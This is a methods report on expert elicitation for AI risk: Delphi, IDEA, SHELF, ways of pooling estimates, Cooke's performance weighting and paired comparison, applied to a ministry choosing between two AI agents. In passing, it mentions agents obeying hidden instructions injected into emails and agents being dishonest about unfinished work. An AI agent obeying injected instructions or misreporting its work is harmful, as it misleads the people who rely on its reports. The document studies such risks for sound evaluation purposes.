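The researchers did not test for consensus on severity, where experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. On average, the experts gave dangerous AI capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if nothing more is done. They might all have given roughly that figure, or a fifth of them might have been nearly certain while the rest saw almost no danger. A minister would want to know which, so the ministry should publish the individual answers next to the average.

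Even a panel this large hardly separated the top risks. The five with the highest mean severity scored between 3.44 and 3.49 out of 5, so their order means very little. The ranking also depended on the question. Overreliance on AI came 20th by severity but eighth when all the experts named up to three risks that worried them most. Some of that difference may come from who answered each question.

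The comparison between the two futures was much clearer, because the same people rated both. Mean severity was 0.36 to 0.53 points lower with pragmatic mitigations, and the drop was statistically significant for all 24 risks. The ministry should likewise have every expert estimate both A and B, so that one person's general pessimism affects both figures. The difference could still be wrong, because anyone who rates a future with mitigations beside one without them will expect the first to look better, and an expert may expect the same of a product with a longer list of safeguards.

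### IDEA and its discussion

The IDEA protocol grew out of requests from the Australian government for better decisions on biosecurity. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, describes how to run it by email and telephone, which makes it affordable for a small organisation.

The organisers begin with a call to explain the purpose and go through the questions. Until the discussion, experts may consult any source and talk to anyone except each other. They get about two weeks to send in their first estimates, and the guide allows another week or two for late replies. An analyst then checks for mistakes, such as a proportion given instead of a percentage, and asks the experts about anything that looks wrong. Each expert receives charts of all the answers, labelled with codenames, and the group's average.

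In the discussion, a facilitator picks questions where the experts' answers differ and asks what could make the true value high or low. The experts compare evidence and check that they have understood the question in the same way. They don't have to agree. Afterwards, each expert privately gives a second estimate, and the analyst combines these estimates with a formula. Under the guide's procedure, the final average excludes anyone who dropped out after the first round.

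Hemming and colleagues suggest recruiting 10 to 20 experts, although they cite evidence that having more than 6 to 12 improves the result only slightly. They also advise asking no more than 15 to 20 questions in a day of face-to-face work. The ministry's table of expected damage has four factors for each of A, B and the present arrangement, so a panel could answer all 12 questions in a day.

The ministry should give out product facts and test results at the start, and hold back only estimates until after the first round. This adapts the guide's advice, which is to hold back all background data until then, so that experts use their own sources and don't anchor on the organisers' numbers. An ecologist may well have her own data about a reef, but few security experts will know how the March version of A's filter behaves.

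### The four-part question

IDEA asks for a range as well as a best guess. The guide prefers questions about frequencies, because people misread them less often than questions about probabilities. After describing the criminals and agent A as before, the ministry could therefore ask:

> Imagine 100 groups like this one, each making one 30-day attempt.
>
> 1. What is the lowest plausible number of groups that would obtain a page?
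> 2. What is the highest plausible number?
> 3. What is your best guess?
> 4. How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

Asking for the limits before the best guess makes an expert think about how the number could be very low or very high. If she gives her best guess first, she tends to stay close to it when she sets the limits. Asking for "plausible" limits discourages useless ones such as 0 and 100. An expert who gives a confidence below 50% is saying that the truth is more likely to be outside her range than inside it, which is rarely what people mean.

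The guide drops the fourth part for the probability of a single event, because people find it hard to say how confident they are in a probability. Asking about 100 groups avoids this difficulty.

Since experts choose their own confidence levels, their ranges aren't directly comparable. The analyst rescales them to a common level *S*, usually 80% or 90%. With lowest value *L*, highest value *U*, best guess *B* and stated confidence *C*, the new limits are:

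lower limit = *B* − (*B* − *L*) × *S*/*C*

upper limit = *B* + (*U* − *B*) × *S*/*C*

Suppose an expert gives a lower limit of 3, an upper limit of 12 and a best guess of 6, with 60% confidence. To rescale to 90%, the analyst multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower limit becomes 6 − 3 × 1.5 = 1.5 and the upper limit becomes 6 + 6 × 1.5 = 15. A colleague who gave the same three numbers with 90% confidence would keep the range of 3 to 12. If a limit comes out below zero, the analyst sets it to zero.

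Hemming and colleagues justify asking experts for a confidence level and then converting it to another by citing an earlier study by Speirs-Bridge and colleagues. That study found that experts were less overconfident when they had to state their own level.

The formula is a rough approximation. For a normal distribution, a 90% interval is about 1.95 times as wide as a 60% one, so multiplying by 1.5 leaves the range too narrow. The guide uses the formula anyway because the rescaled ranges are mainly for making the charts comparable for the discussion, and experts can correct theirs in the second round. If the ministry plans to use the ranges in later calculations, it should ask each expert to confirm the rescaled figures.

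### Whether discussion improves accuracy

In one example from the guide, experts estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Their first estimates averaged 10.16 because one person's figure was far higher than the rest. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure, which became known later, was 0.14.

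The discussion mostly corrected one extreme answer. This was worth doing, but using the median would have achieved much of the same result without discussion. All the other experts had given first estimates of 0.50 or less, so the median was at most 0.50 before anyone spoke.

Better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency started in 2011. Hemming and colleagues report that Anca Hanea and colleagues tested the protocol there and found that adding one discussion to a standard Delphi process improved accuracy. Their guide doesn't give the size of the improvement, and Hanea is one of its authors. The tournament was about geopolitics, where forecasters can learn from frequent news and eventually find out whether they were right. Discussion would probably help a panel on AI agents too, especially with misread questions, but the gain might be smaller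 when nobody has good evidence to share.

With little extra work, the ministry could check whether the discussion itself improves the estimates. It could show everyone the first-round charts, then have half the panel revise their estimates both before and after the discussion. Without this step, an improvement between rounds might come from the discussion, from seeing other people's numbers, or just from thinking about the question twice. The ministry would need some seed questions to tell which estimates were more accurate.

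### Nine experts and 50 estimates

In SaferAI's cyberattack study, published in December 2025, Murray and colleagues used IDEA to estimate how AI would change the risk of ransomware attacks on small firms. The nine experts answered alone, met in an online workshop led by superforecasters, and then answered alone again. In each round, every expert answered the four-part question for all 50 combinations of risk factor and capability level, which came to 200 numbers, plus written reasons. The researchers also tried language models as simulated experts.

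To save work, the researchers left out any factor whose probability was already at least 85% without AI, since AI could hardly raise it further. This shortcut doesn't suit a comparison of products. For example, an injected message may reach both agents 95% of the time today, but if B's new filter cuts that to 40%, organisers who left out this step would miss the difference between the agents.

The experts differed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage they do, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the AI system they were asked about became more capable. Murray and colleagues point out that a probability can't exceed 1, while the number of attackers has no obvious limit, so some of this difference may come from the scales. When the researchers combined the answers into a distribution of total damage, the mean was above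 the upper quartile because a minority of very high outcomes raised it substantially. The answers behind those outcomes deserved the most attention in a discussion.

Experts can disagree widely about quantities and still agree on how two systems compare. If one expert thinks 10 groups would attack system A and 20 would attack system B, and another thinks 100 and 200, their estimates differ tenfold, but they agree that B would attract twice as many attackers. The organisers should calculate each expert's ratio before combining the estimates, or they may overlook this agreement.

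Murray and colleagues also examined whether experts were less certain when they disagreed with the group. For every estimate, they measured the width of the expert's range and the distance between the expert's best guess and the group's mean. They then calculated the rank correlation between the two for each expert, which is high if the expert gives the widest ranges where their guesses are furthest from the group's mean. The correlations varied from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. They suggest that an expert with a low correlation may be systematically overconfident or underconfident.

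The idea is sensible if everyone has the same information, since an expert whose answer is far from those of equally informed colleagues has a reason to doubt it. But someone who has investigated ransomware gangs for years may have good reason to be confident in an answer far from the group's. The correlation could also be misleading if the researchers didn't first put the answers on a common scale. Questions about thousands of attackers produce wider ranges and larger distances than questions about probabilities between 0 and 1, so mixing them would raise the correlation even for an expert who never adjusts her ranges. And, as the researchers acknowledge, the whole group might be far from the truth.

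Some answers were odd. One expert gave a figure about a third of the baseline, which implied that AI would reduce that part of the risk. Murray and colleagues think the expert ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate at all five capability levels of one factor, which could be carelessness or a considered view that AI makes no difference there. An analyst can't tell which from the numbers alone, so the ministry should ask the expert about any answer like this before the second round.

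### SHELF and the joint judgement

Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley developed SHELF at the University of Sheffield. In *SHELF*, Gosling (2018) describes the method's central principle as a facilitator guiding a group as it shares information and reaches a consensus. The facilitator therefore has much more influence over the result than in Delphi or IDEA.

As O'Hagan explains in *Probabilistic judgements e-learning*, SHELF experts usually judge medians and quartiles, and every workshop includes training because most experts find these unfamiliar. For example, an expert estimating the average damage from a successful theft through agent A might set her median at €60,000, meaning that she thinks the true figure is equally likely to be above or below it. She then sets quartiles that divide each half into two equally likely parts. If her quartiles are €20,000 and €200,000, she gives a 25% chance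 to each of four ranges: below €20,000, €20,000 to €60,000, €60,000 to €200,000, and above €200,000. In the roulette method, she instead places counters on a chart divided into columns. If she has 20 counters, each one represents a 5% probability.

The group then compares the individual answers, discusses them, and makes one set of judgements from the viewpoint of a "rational impartial observer". This is an imaginary person who has heard the whole discussion and has no stake in any of the answers. For example, an expert who still prefers €60,000 can accept that such an observer would settle on €90,000. *Expert knowledge elicitation with SHELF* (O'Hagan, 2023) lists the probability method for this stage. With this method, the group judges how likely the quantity is to fall above or below chosen values.

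The result is a full probability distribution, which suits a quantity like damage, where a small chance of a huge loss matters. IDEA's standard version doesn't produce one. Its guide also doesn't specify whether "best guess" means the most likely value, the median or the mean, which can be far apart when the distribution is lopsided. The ministry can remove this ambiguity by defining the term in the question.

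However, a joint judgement can hide a serious disagreement. If half the group thinks a theft would cost €10,000 and the other half thinks €1 million, an observer might reasonably be very uncertain about the cost, but the minister should also know that the panel is split. The report should therefore include each member's answer from before the discussion.

### Choosing a procedure

Delphi gives the best protection against one dominant voice because nobody knows whose comment they are reading, though an expert may still give in to a majority she sees on a chart. IDEA lets people argue in person, but they give their final estimates in private, so a forceful speaker has to convince them rather than wear them down. SHELF is the most vulnerable to a dominant voice because the group has to settle on one answer. SHELF's developers believe that someone without training can run it competently by following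 the documentation carefully. That may be true with a cooperative group, but a novice will struggle if the most senior expert dominates the discussion.

All three methods reduce anchoring by collecting private answers first, but experts can still anchor on a figure in the evidence pack. IDEA does the most to counter overconfidence, because experts give their extremes first and state how sure they are. SHELF relies more on training. Delphi has no standard remedy, so the organisers have to build one into the questionnaire, such as the 100 points in the survey of AI risks. None of these steps proves that an expert's ranges are wide enough, and Hemming and colleagues recommend seed questions to test this.

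Delphi best suits a large or scattered panel, or one whose members can't speak freely in front of each other. IDEA suits a group of about a dozen with several numbers to estimate, particularly if they might interpret the questions differently. SHELF takes more effort per question, so it is best for one or two quantities that matter a lot to the decision.

The ministry should use IDEA for most of its 12 questions and hold a separate SHELF session on damage with the officials who know the files. If one of those officials manages the others, the ministry should use Delphi for that group instead.

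## Combining the experts' estimates

After the last round, the ministry has a separate estimate from every expert and needs one figure for each agent. The choice of formula makes little difference if the experts roughly agree, but it can change which agent looks safer if they don't, so the organisers should choose the formula before they see the answers.

SaferAI ran into this problem in a pilot published in March 2025, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025). SaferAI asked cybersecurity experts what results on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, imply about real crime. It published the experts' individual answers with the pilot.

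### The Cybench pilot

In the pilot's scenario, criminals send targeted phishing emails to a large American company, get into its systems, install malware, and then steal data or money or demand a ransom. The experts estimated only the malware step. They had to assume that the phishing had already worked and that the criminals had full use of a language model. Professional forecasters in another study had put the chance of success without a model at 25%, and the experts received this figure as a baseline.

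Cybench records how long the fastest human team took to solve each exercise. Murray and colleagues picked five exercises, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each, they asked how likely the criminals would be to succeed if that exercise were the hardest their model could solve.

Of the 20 experts invited, 11 accepted and nine came to the two-hour online workshop. The organisers split them into two groups and put people from the same organisation in different ones. Each exercise got 15 minutes: seven and a half to read about it and give a first estimate, five to discuss it, and two and a half to revise. Two experts had to leave after an hour, so seven answered everything. Murray and colleagues then excluded two experts who turned out to have misread the question. That left five complete sets of answers, three from group A and two from group B. Their final estimates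 had these means:

| Exercise | Fastest human team | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28% | 25.5% |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 42% | 27.5% |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 39% | 30% |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 58% | 33% |
| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 72% | 38% |

Murray and colleagues concluded that the models of the time raised the chance of success from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. The first finding is now out of date because it concerned models such as GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In their later cyberattack study, they note that GPT-4o solved 12.5% of the exercises in 2024, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half in 2025.

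Group A's mean fell between the second exercise and the third, which is odd. A model that can solve Unbreakable should normally be able to solve Network Tools too, so it should help criminals at least as much. But two of the three experts lowered their estimates, and one explained that Unbreakable was more tedious than creative. SaferAI later instructed experts to assume that the model can also solve the easier tasks. Organisers should look for inconsistencies like this before combining estimates, because an average will hide them.

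### Two groups that moved apart

The fourth exercise, Just Another Pickle Jail, shows what discussion did to the estimates:

| | First estimates | Final estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 55%, 40%, 60% | 60%, 55%, 60% |
| Group B | 35%, 32% | 33%, 33% |

Within group A, the range of estimates shrank from 20 percentage points to five. Group B's two members ended up with the same estimate. But the gap between the groups' means grew from about 18 points to about 25. An organiser who had run only one of these groups would have thought the discussion had produced a consensus.

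Group A reasoned that many criminal gangs have limited technical skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a great deal. They also thought the harder exercises came close to real malware development. Group B argued that each exercise is an isolated puzzle, while real development involves many connected problems at once, and that few criminals know how to use a model well. On the last exercise, one member of group B wrote that the discussion had led them to focus less on whether the exercise was hard and more on whether it resembled a real network.

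Too few people took part to tell how much of the gap came from discussion. The groups were already 18 points apart in their first estimates for this exercise, though by then they had discussed three other exercises separately. The groups should then have exchanged reasons and estimated again. If the ministry splits its panel, it should leave time for this.

### What one number hides

All the experts in the pilot read the same descriptions of the exercises, but they still disagreed about the inference gap, which is how far success on an exercise carries over to crime. Murray and colleagues argue that building more exercises of this kind won't help. They suggest that the greatest uncertainty about AI risk may be about which measurements mean anything in the real world.

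For the fourth exercise, the mean of the five final estimates is 48.2% and the median is 55%. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) gives a probability of 48.0%. Both means fall between 33% and 55%, a range in which no expert gave an estimate.

The median is 55% only because group A had three members and group B had two. If the expert who answered 55% had shared group B's view and answered 33%, the median would have dropped to 33%. The mean would have fallen less, from 48.2% to 43.8%, but it also depends on how many experts were in each group. The 48.2% is group A's mean weighted by 60% plus group B's weighted by 40%. Using the mean therefore amounts to assuming that group A's view of the exercises is 60% likely to be right, although no one estimated that probability and it results only from who was still in the workshop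 at the end.

The disagreement is even larger for marginal risk. Group A thought the model would add 33 percentage points to the 25% baseline, about four times the eight points that group B expected. A regulator who tolerated up to ten extra points would ban the model on group A's figures and allow it on group B's. The pooled figure of 23 extra points would also lead to a ban, but the regulator couldn't tell from it that the decision depends on whether hacking puzzles resemble real hacking.

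A report would be more useful if it gave both figures, the reason for each, and the evidence that would decide between them. Murray and colleagues recommend uplift studies, which compare people doing a realistic task with and without the model. They also suggest combining tests with unrelated weaknesses and studying why experts disagree about a test.

In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) explain why the gap exists. Their paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts, and Murray is a co-author. Test designers simplify the conditions so that other people can reproduce and compare the results, but risk estimates have to allow for attackers who adapt, varied targets and attacks with many steps. Experts can bridge the gap, but Jackson and colleagues warn that relying on them too heavily shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgement.

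If the ministry's panel splits like this, the organisers should first check whether both groups rank the two agents the same way. If they do, the ministry can choose between them without resolving the disagreement.

### Averaging probabilities or odds

The usual way to combine probabilities is the linear pool, a weighted average:

*P* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ

Here *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the experts' probabilities and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are their weights, which add up to 1. The main alternative is the logarithmic pool, which multiplies the probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight, and then rescales the result:

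*P* = ∏*p*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ / (∏*p*ᵢ^*w*ᵢ + ∏(1 − *p*ᵢ)^*w*ᵢ)

With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is the same as the geometric mean of the odds. In the pilot, the linear and logarithmic pools gave almost the same answer because the estimates were not far from 50%. The two pools can differ a lot for rare events, which are the subject of most safety questions.

Suppose five experts estimate the chance that criminals steal a file through each of the ministry's agents:

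| | Five estimates | Linear pool | Logarithmic pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4%, 4%, 4%, 4%, 4% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4% |
| Agent B | 1%, 1%, 1%, 1%, 20% | 4.8% | 1.9% | 1% |

Agent A is safer by the linear pool, but agent B is safer by the other two methods. Which agent ranks as safer depends on how much weight the ministry gives to the expert who estimated 20%.

The linear pool makes sense if the ministry thinks that one of the five experts is right but can't tell which. There is then a one in five chance that agent B is that dangerous. The logarithmic pool gives much less influence to a single high estimate among low ones, but it is very sensitive to misplaced certainty. If one expert says 0%, the result is 0% unless another says 100%, in which case the formula is undefined.

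The linear pool is the better default for comparing safety, because the only expert who is alarmed may know of an attack that the others missed. But asking her why she is alarmed is better than relying on the formula. The others should raise their estimates for agent B if she has found a real weakness, and she should lower hers if she has misread the question.

### When to sharpen a pooled probability

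Some organisers then sharpen the pooled probability, moving it further from 50%, by raising its odds to a power *a* greater than 1. The argument is that each expert has only part of the evidence, and so is more cautious than someone with all of it would be.

For example, three experts might each start by giving an event a 50% chance. Each then learns a different fact that triples the odds, so each reports odds of 3 to 1, or 75%, and the average is also 75%. If the three facts are independent, someone who knew them all would multiply the odds and get 27 to 1, or about 96%, which is also the result of sharpening with *a* = 3. If all three experts had learned the same fact, 75% would already be right, and sharpening would count that fact three times.

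The ministry's experts have read the same evidence pack and heard each other's reasons, so they share most of what they know. Sharpening suits them less than it suits forecasters who work separately and consult different sources. Even with such forecasters, the organisers should set *a* by checking which value would have worked best on earlier questions with known answers.

Sharpening can also go badly wrong with rare events. Say the risk is 3% under the present arrangement, with no agent, and two experts have separate evidence that agent A is worse, so each says 6%. Sharpening with *a* = 2 turns the pooled 6% into 0.4%, far below the original 3%. This happens because the formula moves probabilities away from 50%, so it lowers the 6% even though both experts' evidence raised the risk above 3%. Combining the two pieces of evidence properly, starting from 3%, gives about 12%.

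### Simulating one expert at a time

Expected damage depends on several factors, and averaging each factor separately can give a result that no expert believes. Suppose one expert expects 100 attacks a year with a 2% chance of success each, and another expects 10 attacks with a 20% chance. Both expect two thefts a year. If the organisers average the factors first, they get 55 attacks with an 11% chance of success, or about six thefts.

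Averaging each factor before multiplying can also make the result too low. If the first expert expects 10 attacks with a 2% success rate and the second expects 100 with a 20% success rate, their totals are 0.2 and 20 thefts, with a mean of 10.1. Averaging the factors first again gives about six, because it doesn't account for the second expert being more pessimistic about both.

Murray and colleagues avoided this problem in the cyberattack study with a simulation. They fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers on every factor. In each run, the simulation picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's distributions, and calculated the damage. The results of many runs formed a distribution that included each expert's uncertainty as well as the disagreement between experts.

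The fitting step matters because the researchers treated a best guess as the expert's most likely value, and averages of most likely values have no clear meaning. For quantities such as damage, they used a distribution with mean (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6, where *a* and *b* are its lowest and highest values and *m* is the most likely one. If an expert's distribution for the damage from one theft runs from €20,000 to €400,000 and peaks at €60,000, its mean is €110,000. Using her best guess instead of this mean in the ministry's calculation would nearly halve the expected damage.

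When comparing two agents, the organisers should use the same expert for both in each run and record the difference. They can then report the share of runs in which agent A came out worse. This share can be misleading if the simulation draws the expert's two estimates separately. An expert who has underestimated the criminals has probably done so for both agents, so treating her errors as unrelated makes the difference look less certain than it is. The factors within one attack can also be correlated. Jackson and colleagues point out that ten factors have 45 possible pairwise correlations, and that most current risk models assume there are none, usually without good grounds.

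### Cooke's classical model

SaferAI's simulation picks every expert equally often. Roger Cooke's classical model instead gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) describes the procedure and one of its weaknesses.

For each seed question, an expert usually gives three numbers, which are her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. If asked how many staff clicked a link in last year's phishing drill, she might say 20, 60 and 150. She is claiming a 5% chance that the true number is below 20, 45% that it is between 20 and 60, 45% that it is between 60 and 150, and 5% that it is above 150. Over many questions, the true answers should fall into the four intervals in roughly those proportions.

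The calibration score measures how well they do. With *N* seed questions, the analyst first calculates

*T* = 2*N* Σ *s*ₖ ln(*s*ₖ/*p*ₖ)

where *s*ₖ is the share of true answers that fell in interval *k* and *p*ₖ is the share that should have. An empty interval contributes zero. The score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds *T*. Roughly speaking, it is the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck.

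For example, two experts might each answer ten seed questions. The true answers fall in the first expert's four intervals 3, 2, 2 and 3 times, so six of the ten are outside her 90% range, when only one should be. This gives her a *T* of 15.0 and a score of about 0.002. The second expert's counts are 0, 5, 5 and 0, which give a *T* of 2.1 and a score of about 0.55.

An expert could avoid surprises by giving very wide ranges, so the model also has an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest range that contains the true answer and every expert's numbers, and extends it by 10% at each end. If *r*ₖ is the share of this range that interval *k* covers, the expert's information score for that question is Σ *p*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ/*r*ₖ). The expert's overall information score is the average over all the questions.

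Suppose the range always runs from 0 to 100. If the first expert always answers 40, 50 and 60, her information score is 1.15. If the second always answers 20, 50 and 80, his is 0.23. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the calibration and information scores, so the first expert gets 0.002 × 1.15 and the second gets 0.55 × 0.23. After rescaling, the second has about 98% of the weight. Calibration dominates because calibration scores can vary by a factor of hundreds or more, while information scores usually vary much less.

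Experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off get no weight. To set the cut-off, the analyst scores the pooled answer on the seed questions as if it came from another expert, and picks the cut-off that gives it the highest combined score. The result is a linear pool of the remaining experts' distributions. On a small panel, one or two experts may get nearly all the weight.

### Whether performance weights work

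Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real expertise. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which Cooke and Louis Goossens compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers scored significantly better on technical questions, in both calibration and information.

It is harder to show that weighting experts this way improves the pooled answer. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, looked at 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015. When they used the same seed questions to set the weights and to test the result, performance weights beat equal weights in all but one study. This is weak evidence, because the weights were set using the answers to the questions they were tested on.

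They therefore also split the seed questions, using some to set the weights and the rest to test them. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Colson and Cooke calculate that if the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result at least this favorable to performance weights would be about 0.001. This is good evidence that the advantage isn't luck, although it doesn't show how large the advantage was. Cooke invented the performance-weighting method, so an independent test would be stronger evidence.

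According to *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, earlier comparisons by Cooke and Goossens had two faults. They tested the experts' weights on the same questions used to set them, and they judged the results by the product of calibration and information, which is the formula the model uses. Setting the weights on some questions and testing them on others fixes the first fault. Fixing the second requires a different measure, such as the distance between the pooled median and the true answer.

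Calleo cites critics who object that the calibration score is not a proper scoring rule, so an expert may do better by misreporting her beliefs. In the ten-question example, the expert with counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0 scored 0.55, but counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1 would have scored 0.83. If he is confident of his answers, he can raise his calibration score by deliberately placing one range far too high and another far too low. Few experts would do this, but a panellist with a stake in one of the products might.

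Calleo's own objection is that the score assumes the seed questions are independent. Suppose all ten are about cybercrime in 2025, and 2025 was unusually quiet. A well-calibrated expert might then overestimate most of the answers and get a very poor score because of a single surprise. In Calleo's simulations, a test based on the standard score rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts, when it should have rejected 5%. He estimates that in three social science studies, 18 to 21 seed questions provided only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, though these estimates depend on how he modelled the links between questions.

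The simplest correction is to replace the number of seed questions with the equivalent number of independent questions. If the first expert's ten questions were equivalent to only five independent ones, her *T* would halve and her calibration score would rise from 0.002 to 0.057. With a cut-off of 0.05, she would then get some weight instead of none. Adding more questions of the same kind has limited value. Under Calleo's model, if every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, any number of them is equivalent to at most about 15 independent questions.

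### Finding seed questions about AI risk

The classical model needs more seed questions than the worked example used. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites a suggestion by the decision analyst Robert Clemen that the method probably needs more than ten to perform well. With ten, a perfectly calibrated expert should have, on average, only half an answer in each outer interval, so one unlucky question can change her score a lot. But each extra question takes time that experts could spend on the questions the ministry needs answered.

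Seed questions should resemble the real ones, which is difficult when the real ones have no known answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, note that people turn to expert judgement when other data don't exist, which makes its accuracy hard to measure. The problem is worse for AI. Jackson and colleagues point out that the catastrophes that risk models describe haven't happened, and that records of near misses are poor. Even for ordinary cyberattacks, sources differ widely on the damage done, so the organisers might mark a correct answer wrong because the official figure is wrong.

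Unpublished test results are the most promising source of seed questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing a risk model's estimates with the results of uplift studies before feeding those results into the model. A panel's organisers could base seed questions on the same results if none of the experts has seen them. The ministry could also hold back some of its own test results and ask how many times in 300 emails agent A obeyed a hidden instruction. It could ask how long agent B's developer took to fix its last reported fault, or how many suspicious logins the security team recorded in the last quarter. Because these questions cover such different subjects, a single surprise is less likely to affect the answers to all of them.

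These seed questions still leave out the hardest part of the task, because an expert can predict test results accurately and have no idea what a criminal gang would do with a stolen file. In the Cybench pilot, both groups might have earned excellent scores on seed questions about hacking exercises, even if one was wrong about malware.

The ministry should therefore use equal weights for its main result and performance weights as a check. If both weightings favour the same agent, the ministry doesn't have to decide how far to trust the seed questions. If they favour different agents, the report should name the seed questions that caused the difference, so that the minister can judge whether doing well on them justifies giving an expert more weight.

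## Asking experts to compare two systems at a time

An expert who can't say whether agent A's risk is 2% or 10% may still be able to say that A looks safer than B. In a paired comparison, the organisers show each expert two systems, or two answers to the same request, and ask only which is safer. They then convert the votes into a score for each system.

The method assumes that people are more consistent when they compare two things than when they judge one alone. *Comparative judgement in education research* (Jones and Davies, 2023) traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone and gives the example of weight, where people's guesses for a single object vary but they agree on which of two objects is heavier. Comparison also removes the effect of some experts being stricter than others. If a strict expert gives system A five points and system B four, and a lenient one gives them eight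 and seven, their grades for each system are three points apart, but both experts choose A.

Most of the evidence comes from education, where examiners compare pupils' essays in pairs instead of marking them. In *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022) warn that the method has become popular, even for high-stakes tests, despite relatively little research on it.

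A vote also gives less information than an estimate. The winner may still be unsafe, since an expert choosing between two dangerous agents has to pick one. The result has no unit, so the ministry couldn't compare it with a ceiling or calculate a marginal risk from it. A partial remedy is to also ask experts whether they would accept each answer from an agent in service.

### From votes to scores

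Thurstone's law of comparative judgement, published in 1927, treats each impression as partly random. When an expert considers system *i*, her impression of its safety varies around an average value *a*ᵢ, following a normal distribution. She votes for whichever system makes the better impression at that moment. In the simplest version, impressions of all systems vary independently with the same standard deviation *σ*, so

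P(*i* preferred to *j*) = Φ((*a*ᵢ − *a*ⱼ)/(*σ*√2))

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. The Bradley–Terry model of 1952 uses a slightly different curve that is easier to work with:

P(*i* preferred to *j*) = exp(*a*ᵢ)/(exp(*a*ᵢ) + exp(*a*ⱼ))

Only the difference between the scores matters, because adding the same number to both leaves the probability unchanged.

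Suppose the ministry collects 20 independent judgements and A wins 15. The odds are 3 to 1, so the difference between the scores is ln 3, or 1.10. Its standard error is 1/√(20 × 0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.52. The 95% range for the difference is therefore 0.09 to 2.11, which corresponds to a probability between 0.52 and 0.89 that an expert prefers A. The experts probably lean towards A, but their preference could be very slight or very strong. If four experts cast five votes each, or all 20 votes concern the same email, the judgements aren't independent and the uncertainty is larger.

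The score measures how reliably experts notice a difference in safety, not how large it is, so a score difference of 1.10 doesn't mean that A is three times as safe. If B has one trivial fault that every expert spots, A wins 20 to 0, and the model has no finite estimate of the score difference. The vote might be only 11 to 9 if B is twice as dangerous but the evidence is hard to find in its logs.

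### When the votes form a circle

Both models place the systems on a single line, so if A beats B and B beats C, A should also beat C. Real panels can break this rule. Suppose a third agent, C, enters the competition and 21 experts vote on every pair:

| | Main concern | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Seven security testers | Resistance to injected instructions | A, B, C |
| Seven auditors | Quality of the logs | B, C, A |
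| Seven office managers | Honesty about unfinished work | C, A, B |

Agent A beats agent B by 14 votes to 7, B beats agent C by 14 to 7, and C beats A by 14 to 7. Judgements that form a cycle like this are called intransitive. Every expert has a firm ranking, but they disagree about which failing matters most. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three agents the same score, so anyone who saw only the scores would think the experts couldn't tell the agents apart. The ministry should publish the vote for each pair as well as the scores.

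Circles also arise by chance. If the three agents were equally safe and every vote were a coin toss, a quarter of panels with an odd number of votes per pair would produce a circle. A circle of 11–10 results therefore means little. A circle in which every margin is at least 14–7 is harder to attribute to chance, because coin tosses would produce one in only about 1 in 600 panels.

A single expert can also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, if she compares one pair on their filters and the next on their logs. Asking for a reason with each vote will show this. The organisers can also ask about one criterion at a time and weigh the criteria themselves afterwards, but experts will find some criteria harder to judge than others. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) reports how far experts agreed when rating chatbots' emotional-support replies, using kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the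 agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.80 for how soothing a reply was but only 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64) for how endorsing it was.

Jones and Davies describe a check for experts who vote unlike the rest. The analyst compares each vote with the statistical model's prediction, identifies any expert who often disagrees with it, and recalculates the scores without that person. In essay marking, such a judge may be careless or may have read the question differently. The organisers of a safety panel should ask such an expert for their reasons before dropping their votes, just as they should with an expert who alone gives a high estimate.

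### How many comparisons are enough

According to Jones and Davies, the usual guideline is ten comparisons for every item, though suggestions range from 5 to 17. Fifty essays would need about 500 comparisons, compared with 1,225 possible pairs. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets from several fields and found that ten per item is generally sufficient. They also recommend requiring a reliability of 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. Reliability is roughly the share of the spread in scores that isn't error. Higher targets need many more comparisons, and in past assessments reaching 0.9 took between 26 and 37 per item. *On the bias and stability of the results of comparative judgment* recommends 41, although that figure comes partly from the conditions of its simulation.

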